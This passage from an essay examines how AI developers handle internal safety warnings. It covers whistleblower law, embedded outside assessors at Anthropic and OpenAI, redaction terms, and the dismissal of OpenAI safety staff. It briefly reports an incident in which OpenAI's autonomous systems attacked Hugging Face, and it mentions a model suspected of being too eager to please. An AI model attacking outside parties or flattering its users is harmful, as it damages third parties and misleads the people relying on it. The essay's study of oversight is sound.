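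Legal protection also depends on whom the employee tells. SB 53's specific protection covers reports to California's attorney general, federal authorities, and people inside the company with authority over the employee or the power to investigate. It does not cover reports to journalists or outside assessors. EU law does protect someone who goes public if the authorities have failed to act in time or the danger to the public is imminent, which is close to what the "Right to Warn" group had asked for.

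### Assessors inside the building

An outside assessor can help an employee who has doubts by investigating them independently. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access" in a September 2026 essay quoted in Gyges's *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026). Sam Altman made a similar pledge for OpenAI.

Anthropic began in October with METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced models. Anthropic explains in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it can't publish all its safety evidence because some is commercially sensitive or useful to attackers. It therefore wants outsiders to see the evidence and publish reasoned conclusions. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) sets out the main terms.

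In November, OpenAI named four assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. METR will look for misbehaviour in the company's largest reinforcement-learning run, and Goodfire will study models' internal workings, mainly for OpenAI's researchers. The other two published their terms, Apollo Research in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

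| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size or length | Six people | Six people for four months | Six weeks from early December 2026 |
| Access | Internal tools, much as Anthropic's own risk assessors have | Agreed models, training data and monitoring records | A handful of models, plus selected tests and transcripts |
| Publication | METR's findings, which Anthropic can't veto | Two reports | One report, on released models only |
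| Redactions | Anthropic can require them in set categories, and decides what falls into each | OpenAI can request them for confidential material, but not because a finding is unfavourable | OpenAI can request them for non-public information |

Transluce writes that its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. It will study at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but can't publish results about that model. The unredacted findings will go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so people above the executives will at least receive them.

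*OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before assessors publish. This makes sense for a security hole that attackers could exploit, but less sense for a doubt about a model due to launch next week, because the public might not learn of the doubt until after the launch.

### What employees can tell an assessor

The rules on assessors talking to staff matter most for softened warnings, because an employee may mention a worry in conversation that they never put in a written report. Anthropic intends its embedded evaluators to speak directly to employees, according to its *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026).

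Apollo's terms at OpenAI are tighter. If an employee who is not on a pre-approved list contacts Apollo, it must involve OpenAI before the conversation becomes substantive, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four organisations seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI responded that assessors can ask to speak to more people and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

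Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the terms, which also let Apollo disclose that OpenAI refused to confirm something. The rule guards against publishing office rumours, but it also makes doubtful warnings hard to publish. A tester who tells Apollo "this model is too eager to please, and I can't prove it" has made a claim that nobody can yet establish. OpenAI could confirm that the tester holds this view, but it doesn't have to.

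Under the rule, Apollo could still run a test because of the tester's remark and publish the result without mentioning the remark. That is perhaps the best use of a vague worry anyway, but it requires that the tester be allowed to talk and that Apollo have access to the right model.

### A disagreement in public

METR's work at Anthropic is the clearest evidence so far that an outside assessor can make a disagreement visible. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report had a section on the danger of AI speeding up AI research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from the models of mid-July were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. An executive who read only that the risk was low would have missed the disagreement about the threshold.

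The public could not check most of the reasoning. A companion report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026), disclosed that Anthropic had redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said the information could help other developers move faster. METR could publish its main conclusions freely and tell readers which important evidence was missing. Disclosed redactions are better than the silent omissions in a chain of summaries, because readers know that detail has been removed.

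METR had already been reviewing Anthropic's risk reports for about a year, so its findings can't be credited entirely to the new access. According to NPR, the report raised concern about how close companies are to using AI to build more powerful AI without human help, and some people in the field called for new regulation. Whether the report changed any decision inside Anthropic isn't public.

Gyges argues that METR can't be a meaningful check because Anthropic could revoke its authority and METR's staff have close social ties to people at AI companies. METR itself discloses these ties. The objection is strong against the claim that METR can stop Anthropic from doing something, but weaker against the claim that it can expose a disagreement, which it did within weeks. Assessors could still soften their criticism of friends, and readers of a published report wouldn't be able to tell.

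### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Around the end of September 2026, OpenAI fired three members of its safety team. Two of them, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, had worked on the company's investigation of an incident in which OpenAI's autonomous systems attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI had asked METR for an independent audit of the incident, and Korbak was METR's technical contact at OpenAI. The third person fired was Jasmine Wang, a programme manager.

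*Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Korbak said OpenAI told him verbally he was fired for how he communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. Wang said she was told she was fired for accessing an executive's e-mail, using access the company had given her for recruiting and had not removed when she asked. OpenAI maintained that a thorough investigation had found clear breaches of its rules on sensitive information, according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*. The company did not link the dismissals to METR or the Hugging Face investigation.

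Outsiders can't tell who is right, because OpenAI hasn't disclosed the specific violations. Other employees may become more cautious whoever is right, because someone who doesn't know which conversation with METR broke the rules can stay safe by avoiding METR altogether. The three former employees wrote that current staff were "afraid to speak", though they had left by then and had an interest in making the claim.

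They also feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal to end its work with METR or to narrow outside assessors' access. OpenAI signed a new agreement with METR six weeks later, so the first fear proved wrong. The access in November was narrower than Altman had promised in September, but no public evidence shows that the dismissals were the reason.

### Who has to respond

Cockpit training taught junior crew members how to challenge a captain and captains how to respond. The arrangements at AI companies do more to help the person who raises a concern than to improve the response.

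| Arrangement | Does it make a challenge easier? | What response does it require? |
|---|---|---|
| Internal channels | Yes, by offering a way round one's manager | Varies by company; Anthropic's 2024 policy promised an investigation of suspected breaches |
| SB 53 | Yes, for grave and specific dangers | Large developers must run an anonymous channel, update the person who reported every month, and brief officers and directors every quarter |
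| EU whistleblower rules | Yes, for suspected breaches | Acknowledgement within seven days and feedback within three months of that |
| METR at Anthropic | Probably, by giving staff an informed outsider to talk to | No duty to adopt METR's findings |
| OpenAI's assessors | Less, where the company controls who talks to them | Disputes over access or redactions can go to the board's safety committee, but nothing in the published terms requires action on a finding |

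SB 53 comes closest to requiring companies to listen. Employees need only a good-faith belief in the danger to use its anonymous channel, a lower standard than the "reasonable cause" needed for protection from retaliation. But a company could write "We are still investigating" every month, launch the model in the meantime, and apparently comply. The Tenerife captain also responded to a warning, with "Oh, yes," and continued the takeoff. No employee or assessor at these companies can take over a launch the way a copilot can take the controls under the two-challenge rule.

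Assessors' warnings can also come too late. In *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, a September 2026 paper from the AI policy research group GovAI, Charnock and colleagues recommend continuous assessment, detailed reports at least every quarter and clear ways to escalate concerns. Quarterly reports would be a large improvement, but OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra within two months of shelving its predecessor, so escalation would have to work within days to affect a launch.

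Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedding may achieve little if findings have little influence on decisions. A company could give findings more influence without handing over control. For example, it could promise not to launch until a named executive had answered an assessor's objection in writing, with a copy to the board. The executive could still reject the objection, but would have to give a reason that others could check.

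There is little evidence that any of this changes decisions. Transluce's pilot was not due to begin until December 2026, and Apollo's four months run into 2027. The companies don't appear to publish how many safety concerns staff raise internally or what happens to those concerns. Public whistleblowing cases are a poor substitute for those figures. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Reporting Culture Whistleblowing Track Record* (2025) lists a leak from xAI about a project that asked more than 200 employees to record their faces to train its chatbot, but it reports no public record of whistleblowing at the Chinese company DeepSeek. The lack of a record could mean that DeepSeek's staff had nothing to report, that managers dealt with their concerns, or that nobody dared to speak.
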